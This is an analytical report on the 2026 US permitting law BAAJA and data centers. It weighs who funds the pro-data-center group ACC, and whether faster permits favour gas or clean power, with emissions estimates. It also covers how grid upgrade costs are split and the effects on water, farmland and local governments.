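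Google's money may have softened NRDC's view of one plant, but it did not win the group's general support for data centers. NRDC argued that restarting the plant would probably benefit both the climate and consumers, and a group worried about emissions could reach that position without Google's money. E&E News' *'A better way to be relevant'* (Colman, 2026) also lists NRDC among the groups stepping up national campaigns over data centers and supporting local fights against them. Rogers-Wright accuses the Sierra Club and others of taking large sums from technology companies as well, but gives no amounts, and the Sierra Club fought BAAJA.

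NRDC's behavior in a private forum supports the same conclusion. In the summer of 2026 the Rockefeller Foundation launched the Responsible Data Center Collaborative, which brought Google, Microsoft and Anthropic together with environmental groups to seek a "national compact" under which data centers would run on clean energy and benefit local economies. More than 100 green and progressive groups objected and NRDC threatened to quit, according to the Politico article *Climate funders convened a data center forum. They triggered a reckoning* (2026), reprinted by the Governors' Wind Energy Coalition.

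The Rockefeller Foundation also gave ACC $240,000 in 2024. The foundation wants a compact close to ACC's advice, which is to build data centers but power them cleanly. If donors shaped ACC's position, an environmental foundation could have pushed it in much the same direction as Amazon could have.

Amazon supports more than one conservative energy group. DeSmog reported that the company sponsored the December 2025 summit of C3, a conservative climate group. That suggests Amazon is looking for allies on the right, which fits the idea that funders choose groups that agree with them. But Amazon could also be trying to win such groups over.

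### Records that would settle it

The most useful evidence would be the date of each company's first gift. If Amazon or Anthropic started giving before April 2025 and ACC had no plans to work on data centers until then, the critics would have a much stronger case. If the gifts came later, the companies probably chose a group that already agreed with them, although ACC could also have taken its position in the hope of attracting their money.

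ACC could answer most of this question by publishing its donor lists since 2023 and the agreements that came with the gifts. An agreement to fund work on data centers would be stronger evidence than a general donation. The companies could publish the same information without ACC's consent. ACC's board minutes and emails would show when it decided to support data centers and whether anyone mentioned donors.

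Some of the evidence will come from required filings. ACC PAC's first-quarter report should identify the sources of its $773,479, or at least the organizations that passed the money on. Lobbying reports for the last quarter of 2026, due in January 2027, will cover ACC Action's campaign for BAAJA in October and November. ACC Action's 2025 return will show whether it still depends on a few large donors, but not who they are.

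## Will faster permits bring gas plants or clean power?

At the signing ceremony on 3 December, Trump promised new pipelines, power plants and refineries, according to Heatmap's *13 Thoughts About the Permitting Reform Law* (2026). Whitehouse and Heinrich, the bill's Democratic authors, did not attend. They had backed it largely because they expect new power lines to bring more wind and solar power onto the grid. The law makes both pipelines and power lines easier to build, so the dispute is about which effect will be larger.

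Gas will probably supply much of the new power for data centers opening in the next few years, whether or not permits get faster. Developers had already planned a large amount of gas power under the old rules. The law would help clean power mainly through transmission, but that benefit would come later, and it is uncertain whether it would outweigh the extra gas.

### Why developers are choosing gas

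Developers choose gas mainly because they don't want to wait for the grid. A new data center typically waits seven years for a standard connection, according to Power 107's *Surge in gas-fired power for data centers, with Texas leading*. An on-site gas plant that powers the data center directly lets the developer start earlier.

Gas plants can also run day and night, as most data centers do. A solar farm needs batteries or another source at night, and wind can drop for days. Nuclear and geothermal plants are steady too, which is why ACC recommends them, but a reactor ordered today will not produce power this decade.

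Between February 2024 and March 2026, utilities more than tripled their forecast of data centers' electricity use in 2035, from about 400 terawatt-hours a year to about 1,350, according to analysts at S&P Global. These forecasts may be too high, because developers often ask several utilities to power the same project. But the grid supplied about 64.4 gigawatts to US data centers in 2025, up 25% in a year and more than the 58 gigawatts S&P Global (2026) had forecast.

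By comparison, data centers worldwide had only about 2 gigawatts of on-site gas power operating in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). Nearly all of the boom in on-site gas is still only planned.

### How much gas is planned, and how much is under construction

The most quoted figure for gas power planned for US data centers is 189 gigawatts, from the nonprofit Global Energy Monitor. *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double* (Martos, 2026) reports this total for plants of at least 50 megawatts whose main customer would be a data center. It includes plants that developers had announced, were preparing to build or were building by the middle of 2026. The total was 97 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Down To Earth's *US gas power proposals linked to data centres nearly doubled*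 (2026).

The trend's usual starting point, about 4 gigawatts, is less certain. Some accounts date it to early 2024, but Power 107 dates it to early 2025. The definition may also have changed. *Betting big on data centers, U.S. now leads world* (Martos, 2026) described the January total as on-site power, while the August report also covers plants "dedicated" to data centers. A wider definition could explain some of the growth, but surely not most of it.

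Only 16.9 of the 189 gigawatts, or 9%, were under construction. In March, the research firm BloombergNEF made a separate count from permits, news reports and company announcements. It found 114 gigawatts of planned on-site gas worldwide, almost 90% of it in the United States, with about 7.5 gigawatts under construction. The counts cover different dates and places, but in both, less than a tenth of the total was under construction.

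Many of the other projects will never be built. More than half of the data center projects in Martos's count have no named manufacturer for their turbines or engines, and nearly a quarter have no start year. Martos says in Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming* (2026) that it is "nearly impossible" to tell the serious proposals from the fanciful ones. Michael Thomas of the market research firm Cleanview estimates that about 30% of proposed US gas projects have historically reached operation, according to Human Progress' *US data centers are driving a surge in gas fired power projects*. At that rate, about 57 of the 189 gigawatts would reach operation, slightly less than the grid supplied to data centers in 2025. The rate could be lower this time because turbines are scarce, or higher because technology companies have more money than most power developers.

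The supply of turbines probably limits new gas plants more than permits do. Turbine orders in 2025 were the highest since 2000, and manufacturers' backlogs stretch through 2030. Some developers are instead buying piston engines and smaller turbines, which arrive sooner but burn more fuel for the same electricity. The capacity of engines planned for data centers more than tripled in six months, to 45 gigawatts.

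All of these plans predate BAAJA. Developers also want to build 77 of the 189 gigawatts in Texas, where the law should matter least, because the main Texas grid is largely outside FERC's authority over transmission and a pipeline that stays within the state usually needs no FERC approval. The gas boom started without faster federal permits, which weakens the opponents' claim that such permits will cause one. It also weakens ACC's suggestion that slow permits keep data centers from using cleaner power, at least for a developer who needs electricity by 2028.

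### What the law does for each source

Long lines connect distant wind and solar farms to cities and data centers. They also let a region where the wind is blowing supply one where it isn't, so the grid needs less backup. But each line may need approval from several states and many landowners. SunZia, a line from a New Mexico wind farm toward Arizona and California, spent nearly two decades in permitting and litigation (St. John, 2026, *Transmission lines are the big winner of new permitting reform bill*). ACC's figure of a decade or more for a major line is close to the ten-year average for interstate lines in Rhodium Group's *Estimating the US Energy System Impacts*.

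In 2005 Congress gave FERC a "backstop" power to approve some interstate transmission lines that states had not approved, but courts narrowed it, and FERC could use it only in corridors designated by the Energy Department. Orrick explains that BAAJA extends the power beyond those corridors. Under the new law, a developer can go to FERC if a state has not decided within a year. Regional grid operators must also plan new lines and connections for new power plants together, at least every two years. At present a wind farm can wait years to connect, only to learn that it must pay for a major upgrade that nobody had planned.

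The law also gives geothermal and hydropower their own sections. Nuclear power, which ACC usually lists first, is not a heading in the Congressional Research Service's table of contents or one of the 12 topics in the Institute for Progress's *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026). Reactors still benefit from the general changes to NEPA because they need federal licenses.

The law helps gas mainly by helping pipelines, which get faster state water decisions, lighter reviews and protection from lawsuits. This matters most in places such as New England, where pipelines lack the capacity to supply many new gas plants. The law also helps LNG export terminals. In *Permitting 'reform' bill likely to accelerate construction of pipelines, LNG terminals* (2026), Oil & Gas Watch expects the law to speed up pipelines and terminals, along with power lines that could serve wind and solar farms.

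The behind-the-meter provisions are harder to classify. Resources for the Future's *Projected Effects of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* describes wider access to wholesale electricity markets for "distributed energy resources", meaning generators and batteries near customers. A data center could earn money this way with solar panels and batteries or, as the 185 groups warned, with a gas plant. Charging data centers for the grid costs they cause could also lead some to avoid the grid by building their own plants. For the next few years, those plants would mostly burn gas.

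| Provision | Which sources gain most |
|---|---|
| FERC can approve interstate lines when states don't decide | Wind and solar, and any other plant far from its customers |
| Joint planning of lines and new connections | Wind, solar and batteries waiting to connect, and also gas |
| Lighter review for better wires on existing lines | Any plant on a congested part of the grid |
| Geothermal and hydropower sections | Geothermal and hydropower |
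| Faster water decisions and lighter review for pipelines | Gas, including exports |
| Market access for on-site power | Gas engines, batteries and solar |
| Protection for permits already issued | Wind and solar under Trump, perhaps gas under a later president |

The transmission provisions favor clean power, but they don't guarantee it. A new line carries electricity from any source, and an underused coal plant could use it to reach more customers. Manish Bapna, who heads NRDC, supported these provisions but opposed the bill partly for this reason. Canary Media's *Permitting reform is a big, controversial bet* reports that clean energy supporters expected the bill to help renewables and the grid more than fossil fuels. That seems right for the electricity sections alone, but the pipeline and export provisions make the overall effect much harder to judge.

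### What the models found

Several research groups tried to estimate the net effect. Resources for the Future used ReEDS, a model developed at a national laboratory. It divides the US power system into 90 regions and calculates which plants and lines would meet demand. In the main scenario, BAAJA increases total transmission capacity by 30% by 2041 and more than doubles the capacity between regions. Annual carbon dioxide emissions from power plants soon fall by about 200 million metric tons, and the total reduction through 2041 is about 1.8 billion tons. The model covers only electricity, so it leaves out the gas that new pipelines would carry to factories or export terminals.

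Rhodium Group included gas pipelines and exports in its modeling. It compared current policy with the bill as introduced in September, before the sponsors' amendment. It projected that the bill would add 17 to 249 gigawatts of clean power by 2040. LNG exports would be 8–15% higher, on top of a large increase already under way. US greenhouse gas emissions in 2040 would be lower in every scenario, by 5 to 148 million tons, though the smallest reduction is close to zero.

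These US totals also leave out the carbon dioxide from burning exported gas abroad. World emissions could fall if that gas replaces coal, but would rise if it replaces wind or solar.

Kevin Kircher, an engineer at Purdue University, reached the opposite conclusion in *Potential impacts of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026). The paper compares 2025 as it happened with a modeled 2025 in which BAAJA was in full effect. The model gives at least a 75% chance that the law would raise energy-related emissions. For every extra kilowatt-hour of clean electricity, the country would emit another 1.7 kilograms of greenhouse gases, mostly because it would use more fossil fuel. For comparison, a coal plant emits about 1 kilogram per kilowatt-hour.

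Most of the disagreement is about demand. Kircher objects in *Why I don't believe BAAJA would reduce emissions* (2026) that the favorable models generally assume the country would use the same amount of electricity with or without the law. But if power lines and pipelines are easier to build, more data centers can connect, and if power gets cheaper, other customers will use more too. Clean sources then have to cover all the extra demand just to keep emissions level.

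This is a strong objection, because supporters such as ACC want the law so that the country can power more data centers. But Kircher's illustration proves less than it seems to, because its result depends on the exact values of two assumed percentages, and nobody knows either that precisely. Kircher assumes that the law raises electricity demand by up to 2.5% and clean generation by up to 5%, which covers 90% of the new demand. Gas supplies the rest, so emissions rise slightly. If clean generation rose by 5.6% instead, it would cover all of the new demand and emissions would not rise.

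Kircher also estimates that the law would add about 100 million tons of emissions a year outside the electricity sector, through methane leaks and greater use of gas. That would roughly cancel out the savings the favorable models suggest. However, Rhodium's model already includes some of these emissions, so adding Kircher's 100 million tons to its results would count some of them twice.

Opponents also judge BAAJA by whether it would cut emissions enough. Stockman (2026), in *BAAJA’s Epic Climate Fail*, points out that even in Rhodium's best case, US emissions in 2040 would be 2.1 billion tons above what Stockman's organization, Oil Change International, considers necessary for a livable climate. This gap is a good argument against presenting BAAJA as a climate plan, but it doesn't show that the country would emit less without the law. Oil Change International also wrote a factsheet on the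 modeling with the Center for Biological Diversity, announced in *BAAJA Proponents’ Own Modeling Illuminates Bill’s Failures* (2026).

It is unclear who paid for the Rhodium and Resources for the Future studies. Stockman reports that the bill's sponsors promoted it with preliminary figures from Rhodium before Rhodium published its analysis, and that Rhodium then expressed support for the bill. The Center for Climate and Energy Solutions, whose sister organization lobbied for BAAJA, produced another favorable study with the firm Greenline Insights. Kircher publicly argued against the climate case for the bill. NRDC's finding may therefore be the most useful, because NRDC fought the bill and still found that its transmission reforms could bring "real but modest" climate benefits.

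### Carbon dioxide from one gas-powered data center

Suppose a data center can draw up to 1 gigawatt, uses 80% of that on average, and gets all of its electricity from gas. Its yearly emissions are:

Carbon dioxide = maximum power × hours in a year × average use × fuel per unit of electricity × carbon dioxide per unit of fuel

The first three terms give 1,000 megawatts × 8,760 hours × 0.8, or about 7.0 million megawatt-hours. The US Environmental Protection Agency's standard factor is about 53.06 kilograms of carbon dioxide per million British thermal units (Btu) of gas burned. Fuel use depends on the equipment. A combined-cycle plant, which uses its exhaust heat to generate more electricity, needs about 6.5 million Btu per megawatt-hour. The table uses 9 million for engines and simpler turbines.

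| | Combined-cycle plant | Engines or simpler turbines |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity used | 7.0 million MWh | 7.0 million MWh |
| Gas burned | 45.6 trillion Btu | 63.1 trillion Btu |
| Carbon dioxide per year | 2.4 million metric tons | 3.3 million metric tons |

The lower figure is about what 525,000 typical American cars emit in a year. It is also close to what the data center would cause if it bought average US grid power, because much of that power still comes from gas and coal. Emissions depend heavily on the choice of equipment, which is worrying because engines and gas turbines make up nearly half of the capacity planned for data centers, compared with 17% of other gas projects worldwide.

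The calculation leaves out leaks. If 1% of the gas escapes before the plant burns it, the methane adds roughly 10% to the warming effect measured over a century, and nearly three times as much over 20 years.

At the rates in the table, the 16.9 gigawatts under construction would emit 41 to 57 million tons a year. The real total should be lower, because on-site plants usually have spare capacity in case a unit fails. Even so, it could be several times the smallest emissions cut that Rhodium expects from BAAJA in 2040.

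### What ACC's corporate funders would buy and sell

Of the four companies that Green names as ACC funders, Amazon and Anthropic could get their electricity from several sources, while ExxonMobil and Continental benefit if data centers choose gas.

Anthropic has made a $3.4 billion deal for gas generating equipment, and its securities filing describes gas-related risks to investors. Martos assumes that a complete combined-cycle plant costs $2,000 per kilowatt and a simpler turbine plant $1,375. At those prices, $3.4 billion would pay for roughly 1.7 to 2.5 gigawatts, or more if the deal covers only equipment. The company has also joined the Rockefeller Foundation's talks on a clean energy compact. The gas deal and the compact could be compatible if the equipment is temporary or ends up as backup. If the equipment runs around the clock for 20 years, the compact would have to rely on clean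 power bought elsewhere.

Amazon has bought clean power for much longer. It has pledged net-zero emissions by 2040, and it says that since 2023 it has matched all the electricity it uses with renewable energy. The matching is annual, so a data center can run on gas at night while Amazon counts solar power that a farm elsewhere produced at noon. In June 2025, Amazon also agreed to buy up to 1,920 megawatts from Susquehanna, an existing nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. That power is low-carbon but not new, so other customers may now get more of theirs from gas. Amazon's October 2024 investment in the reactor developer X-energy would add new capacity, with a goal of more than 5 gigawatts by 2039. ACC recommends this kind of project, but the new reactors will arrive long after the data centers now under construction.

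The boom means more gas customers for Continental Resources and ExxonMobil. Continental mainly produces oil, but its wells also yield a lot of gas. The 1-gigawatt data center in the example would burn about 120 million cubic feet of gas a day. At an assumed price of $4 per million Btu, its yearly fuel bill would be about $180 million. The plants under construction for data centers could use 2 billion cubic feet a day or more, around 2% of US gas production. Producers that don't supply these plants could benefit too, because S&P Global's analysts expect the turbine orders to raise gas prices generally.

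ExxonMobil could also gain from easier LNG exports, which have nothing to do with AI, because it owns 30% of Golden Pass, an export terminal in Texas. It also wants to sell electricity to data centers from gas plants it announced in December 2024, which would capture more than 90% of their carbon dioxide and store it underground. If that worked, emissions in the combined-cycle example would fall from 2.4 million tons to about 0.24 million, plus some from powering the capture equipment. Nobody had built such a gas plant at that scale when ExxonMobil announced the plan. Methane would also still leak from wells and pipelines.

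### What the next few years could show

Global Energy Monitor's next counts will show how many of the 189 gigawatts get built. A rise in construction alone would not prove the opponents right, because BAAJA may not have caused it. Comparing states would be more informative. If gas construction after 2026 grows much faster in states that depend on new interstate pipelines than in Texas, faster permits are a likely cause.

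For transmission, the first sign will be whether developers use FERC's wider authority and courts uphold it. Rhodium expects companies to build lines between regions at nearly three times the rate of the past decade. If the rate has hardly changed by the early 2030s, most of the clean power projected in the favorable models will not be built. The outcome also depends on which plants connect to the new lines.

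Researchers will also need to track demand. Utilities' forecast of 1,350 terawatt-hours for data centers in 2035 predates the law, so it can serve as a rough baseline. If data centers use far more than that and clean sources don't cover the difference, Kircher's objection will look right. Finally, companies could publish how many hours their on-site gas plants run each year, because a plant that runs constantly until a grid connection arrives and then becomes backup does far less damage than one that keeps running constantly.

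## Who pays for the grid, and what happens to water and farmland

ACC argues that companies can build data centers without pushing the costs onto their neighbors if they pay for the grid upgrades they cause and choose their sites carefully. BAAJA makes data centers pay for more of the grid but does very little about where companies build them. Most decisions about water and farmland stay with states, local governments and the companies.

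### How everyone comes to pay for one customer's power line

When a utility builds a power line, it normally recovers the cost from all its ratepayers over several decades, rather than billing the customer who needed the line. It does this by adding the cost to its rate base, the investment on which regulators allow it to earn a profit. Utilities recover the cost of power plants they own in the same way. For high-voltage lines, FERC approves the charges. Put simply, the utility divides the yearly cost of its whole network by the demand at the busiest hour, and every customer pays the same price per megawatt.

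Sharing the cost of a new line among all customers is reasonable when thousands of small customers each add a little demand and all use the line, but it works badly when one data center needs as much power as a city. Kershaw, Wilson and colleagues (2026) write in *Federal Transmission Pricing* that gigawatt-scale projects are emerging faster and in greater concentration than the grid's designers planned for. Harvard's Belfer Center found this cost sharing breaking down in Virginia and Texas, the two biggest data center markets.

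The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, found that utilities on the PJM grid spread roughly $4 billion of data center connection costs over all customers in 2024, according to Data Center Frontier's *Study Finds $4B in Data Center Grid Costs Shifted to Consumers* (2025). Energy Central's *The real cost of connecting data centers to the grid* reports that data centers paid for their own connections in 5% of projects. Since utilities recover such costs over decades, customers probably didn't pay the $4 billion in a single year.

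The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2026), the state's official advocate for utility customers, wants FERC to change the practice. In a May complaint, it argued that data centers should pay 100% of the upfront cost of network upgrades, with appropriate credits, and also pay for using the system. A FERC order of 18 June strengthened the state's case, according to Inside Climate News' *FERC Order Bolsters Maryland Case Against Billions in Data Center Grid Costs*.

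A new data center doesn't always raise other people's bills, because it also helps pay for existing lines. The consulting firm E3 (2026) concluded that data centers can ease pressure on rates if the grid has room for them and regulators design the charges well.

### One upgrade under the old rule and the new one

Suppose a region's customers need 9,000 megawatts at the busiest hour, and its transmission network costs $450 million a year. A new data center then needs another 1,000 megawatts and a $1 billion upgrade, which costs $100 million a year to finance and maintain.

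| | Before the data center | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing network, per year | $450 million | $450 million | $450 million |
| Upgrade, per year | None | $100 million | $100 million |
| Data center pays | None | $55 million | $145 million |
| Everyone else pays | $450 million | $495 million | $405 million |

Under the old rule, the data center accounts for a tenth of demand, so it pays a tenth of the total, and everyone else's costs rise by $45 million. Under the new rule, shown in the last column, the data center pays for the whole upgrade and a tenth of the existing network, and everyone else saves $45 million. If two million households account for half of the remaining demand, each pays about $11 a year more under the old rule and about $11 less under the new one.

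That column shows one plausible reading of BAAJA. It fits Evergreen Action's *BAAJA Is a Clean Energy Affordability Bill* (2026), which says data centers would pay "more than the costs they incur". But FERC still has to work out the actual charges. The example also supports E3's point. If the upgrade had cost less than $500 million, the other customers would have saved money even under the old rule.

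In the example, it is obvious who needs the upgrade, but on real grids it can be harder to tell. In *Are data centers really paying their share?* (Paullin, 2026), an expert says that local projects are fairly easy to trace to one data center, while it is harder to tell who benefits from regional upgrades. A new line across three states might serve a data center and also bring cheaper power to several cities. ACC asked FERC to charge large users only for upgrades they directly cause. Under a narrow reading of "directly", other customers would pay for much of that line.

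### The $55 billion estimate

The best-known figure for what data centers would pay comes from the consulting firm Grid Strategies. Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA*, estimate that utilities could collect $55 billion in transmission costs from data centers under the bill, $35 billion more than under current policy. Edwards reports that the total covers a decade.

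The method compares two pricing policies. Data centers would pay about $20 billion under current policy. BAAJA would make utilities charge them more and use the extra money to lower other customers' transmission charges. The $35 billion would therefore move from data centers to other ratepayers, without reducing the cost of the grid itself.

That averages $3.5 billion a year over ten years. Americans buy roughly 4 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, so savings spread evenly across those kilowatt-hours would come to about $9 a year for a typical household. The savings would be larger near clusters of data centers and close to zero elsewhere.

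Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy founded by Laura and John Arnold, supported the study. Grid Strategies works for clients on expanding and integrating the grid, so it isn't neutral on a law that encourages new lines. The estimate appeared on 2 November, before the sponsors amended the bill. It will be too high if fewer data centers connect to the grid than expected, or if more of them avoid the new charges by generating their own power. Many data centers in Texas may also avoid them, since FERC has little authority there.

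Congress may also shrink the total. On 3 December, the day BAAJA became law, the Senate passed a follow-up bill from Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, by unanimous consent. According to Johnson (2026), in *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole*, the bill would exempt data centers that mainly provide internet or cable access, telecommunications or similar services from paying for grid upgrades. Lawyers at Earthjustice warn that the wording could cover cloud computing and AI services such as ChatGPT and Claude, though they concede its effect is uncertain. If FERC read the exemption that broadly, little of the $35 billion might be left. The House will probably vote on 8 December, and the bill needs a two-thirds majority to pass. In a draft letter, *House Oppose Exemptions to Data Center Ratepayer Protections* (2026), opponents complain that the Senate passed the bill without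 debate or a recorded vote.

### Costs that stay with state regulators

Heinrich's office describes the law as making large data centers cover both their electricity and the grid upgrades they need. But Kircher and Cha (2026) write in *BAAJA, data centers, and (un)affordability* that Section 2107 gives FERC firm instructions and deadlines only for transmission, which makes up about 15% of a retail electricity bill. Most of the rest pays for power plants and local distribution wires. They say the law mostly outlines voluntary steps for states on those costs.

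Kircher and Cha opposed the bill, but the more favorable study supports them on this point. Goggin and colleagues describe the law's "Ratepayer Protection Floor" as a set of policies that states could adopt. Because states can decline, the "floor" doesn't guarantee ratepayers a minimum level of protection.

States have good reason to act anyway, because if a utility builds a power plant for a data center that closes early or never opens, other customers can end up paying for it. Regulators call this a stranded cost. They can guard against it by setting special rates for very large customers, with terms such as long contracts, deposits or minimum payments. The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy Technical Analysis Survey* (2026) reviews such tools. *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (Howland, 2026) reports that more states are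 adopting special rates. Evergreen Action says BAAJA keeps families from paying for a data center that shuts down, but that seems true only where state regulators ensure it.

PJM has proposed to stop buying future capacity for new large customers that don't bring their own power supply, starting with its auction for 2029–30, according to the American Public Power Association. States and utilities would still decide how to share the retail costs.

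The House had passed a broader bill in September. For customers above 100 megawatts, it covered power plants, distribution and transmission, but it only required state commissions to consider making data centers pay, according to Latitude Media's *One Senate Democrat's answer to Trump's ratepayer protection pledge*. Heinrich blocked it, saying it didn't go far enough (CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans* (2026)). His alternative covered only transmission, as do the binding rules in BAAJA. Congress has still not written a firm national rule for the largest part of the electricity bill.

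The projected savings are modest even with all of BAAJA's provisions in effect. *Estimating the US Energy System Impacts of BAAJA* (King, Bower and colleagues, 2026), which presents Rhodium Group's modeling, projects that household electricity bills in 2040 would be $50–78 a year lower with BAAJA than without it. Part of the savings comes from the data center charges and part from connecting cheaper power plants. Kircher and Cha object that a few dollars a month would be hard to tell apart from the effects of weather or inflation. They also point out that BAAJA doesn't protect gas customers, who could pay for new pipelines to data centers or pay more for gas because data centers burn so much of it.

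### Water

Data centers use very little of the country's water. *Data Center Resource Consumption, Policy Priorities, and Regulatory Intervention* (Curtin, 2026) reports that they consumed about 17.4 billion gallons for cooling in 2023, roughly three times as much as in 2014, and puts their share of national water use at 0.015%. Curtin calculated this share by dividing the water data centers consumed by all the water Americans withdrew, much of which goes back into rivers. Their share of the water Americans consumed is perhaps three times higher, but still tiny.

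Companies rarely publish how much water individual data centers use. In The Dalles, Oregon, city records released in 2022 showed that Google's data centers used about 355 million gallons in 2021, more than a quarter of the city's total water use. Another well-documented site, the National Security Agency's data center in Utah, takes millions of gallons a month from private wells and a local utility, but this is only a small fraction of the water diverted from the shrinking Great Salt Lake.

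Some of the largest figures for data center water use are projections or combine different kinds of use. Blaze Media's *Data centers are a hidden tax on your burger* (2026), a conservative opinion column, reports that a planned data center in Amarillo, Texas, could use 912 million gallons a year and that Texas data centers used 49 billion gallons in 2025. The statewide figure is nearly three times the 2023 national figure for data center cooling, so it probably includes water used at power plants.

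A data center's water use depends largely on its cooling system. Evaporative cooling removes heat by evaporating water, which the operator must keep replacing. A closed system recirculates the same water and releases the heat through fans or chillers. It needs far less water but usually more electricity. Curtin notes that outsiders can't easily verify how widely companies use closed systems.

Saving water at the data center can mean using more at a power plant. The 1-gigawatt data center in the emissions example uses 7.0 million megawatt-hours a year. A combined-cycle gas plant with cooling towers typically evaporates about 200 gallons per megawatt-hour, so powering that data center would use about 1.4 billion gallons a year, more than the Amarillo project expects to use. Simple gas turbines and engines need much less water but burn more gas. Nuclear plants, which ACC recommends, usually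 evaporate more water per megawatt-hour than gas plants, while wind and solar farms need almost none.

The national share doesn't reflect local water shortages. Beverly Morris, a retired woman who lives about 400 yards from a Meta data center outside Atlanta, has to flush her toilet with a bucket because her well has lost pressure, a change she noticed after construction. The timing doesn't prove that Meta caused the problem, and the company tested her water and reported nothing abnormal. But Curtin stresses that people in her position have a hard time establishing liability or getting compensation. Roughly two-thirds of new data centers under development in 2022 were in places where water was already scarce.

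BAAJA sets no limit on a data center's water use, and its changes to Section 401 make it harder for states to protect their waters through federal permits. ACC's advice to reuse brownfields doesn't protect the water supply of nearby farms if a data center on an old factory site draws from the same depleted aquifer.

### Farmland

There doesn't seem to be a national count of farmland converted to data centers, but a rough upper estimate is less than 0.1% of the United States' approximately 880 million acres of farmland. This assumes that all of the roughly 1,500 planned data centers facing local opposition go ahead and take 500 acres of farmland each, for a total of 750,000 acres. The real share is probably lower, because many sites are smaller and some aren't on farmland.

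In the Blaze column, Daniel Horowitz cites Indiana's loss of 345,000 acres of agricultural land between 2010 and 2022. But he acknowledges that housing caused much of the loss, and nearly all of it came before the AI boom.

The local share of farmland lost matters more to farmers than the national share because they can't replace a lost field with a distant one. Solar projects have secured 4–12% of some of the most fertile cropland in Pulaski, Starke and Jasper counties in Indiana, according to Reuters figures in the column. Cropland rents in Pulaski County have reportedly risen 26% since 2020, which benefits landowners who lease to solar companies but hurts young farmers who rent. The column gives no comparable figures for data centers.

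A data center's power supply can take up far more land than its buildings. The Amarillo project's planned 18 million square feet of floor space would cover about 413 acres if it were all on one story. Horowitz estimates that solar power for a 1-gigawatt data center would need 5,000 to 10,000 acres, at 5 to 10 acres per megawatt. That estimate is too low for round-the-clock use, because solar panels average only about a quarter of their maximum output. Supplying 7.0 million megawatt-hours a year would take about 3,200 megawatts of panels, or 16,000 to 32,000 acres.

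A company could follow ACC's advice to build its data center on an old factory site and use renewable power, yet still cover thousands of acres of cropland with solar panels. Building the panels on poor land, or letting sheep graze beneath them, would reduce the conflict with farming. Nuclear power needs much less land than solar but more water.

Transmission lines also cross farms, and BAAJA makes some of them easier to approve. The Senate's follow-up bill would give landowners some protection by letting FERC require developers to restore land and by making developers log their contacts with landowners, according to Johnson. The House will therefore vote on help for farmers and an exemption for data centers in the same bill.

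### What a county can still do

Evergreen Action describes BAAJA's Data Center Community Assistance Program as federal technical assistance to help communities evaluate proposed data centers. This could help a rural county with no engineer on its staff, which may otherwise have to rely on the developer's figures for water and power. But advice doesn't give a county any new authority over the developer. The advisers would also work for an administration that wants more data centers, so the county might reasonably ask for a second opinion.

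It could find one in the Federation of American Scientists' *A Guide to Better Data Center Policy for Local Governments* (2026), which analyzes eight community benefits agreements. In these contracts, a developer commits to things like payments or noise limits, usually in exchange for local support. Local Progress' *No Buildout For Billionaires* (2026), written for officials who want to slow or stop data centers, recommends stricter approval rules because companies count on getting permission before a community has assessed the risks. Both guides are most useful before a local government votes, since it has much less leverage after approving a project.

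Local governments keep whatever powers their states give them, and some have used these to block data centers. In June 2026, residents of Monterey Park, California, became the first in the country to ban data centers by public vote, and only another ballot measure can overturn the ban (GovTech's *These SoCal Residents Are Nation’s First to Ban Data Centers* (2026)). Commissioners in Socorro County, New Mexico, unanimously approved a one-year moratorium after a developer withdrew, according to Rep. Gabe Vasquez's office (*Rep. Gabe Vasquez Demands Accountability*). Texas counties, including Brazoria County, have much weaker powers over land use.

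A local government can often reject a proposed data center but has little say over electricity bills. The National Association of Counties' *U.S. Senate Energy and Natural Resources Ranking Member introduces legislation* notes that counties don't directly regulate electricity markets and encourages them to contact their state regulators. A county that rejects a data center may still help pay for the power lines that serve one in the next county.

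Local and state governments also decide on tax breaks. The industry says data centers bring counties far more money than they cost in services, but AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* reports that the few states that have checked lose 52 to 70 cents of every dollar they give up in sales tax exemptions. Both can be true, because a county can collect property tax from a data center while the state forgoes sales tax on its equipment.

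| Cost or harm | What BAAJA does | Who decides the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission upgrades | Makes large data centers pay more, with a possible exemption pending | FERC |
| Power plants and local wires | Suggests safeguards that states may adopt | State regulators |
| Gas customers' bills | No specific protection | Mostly state regulators |
| Water | No limit on use, and less state power under Section 401 | States, cities and water utilities |
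| Farmland | Leaves data center siting alone and eases approval of some power lines | Local governments and landowners |
| Noise | No protection | Mostly local governments |
| Tax breaks | Leaves them alone | States and local governments |

Noise gets less attention than water or electricity bills, but AI Now links the constant sound of generators and cooling equipment to headaches, stress and disrupted sleep. None of the economic models of the bill include these effects. NRDC's *BAAJA Electric Sector Modeling* (2026) says that every analysis so far, including its own, has covered only emissions and energy prices, not other environmental or health harms. Someone living beside a data center could therefore be worse off even after saving $78 a year on electricity.
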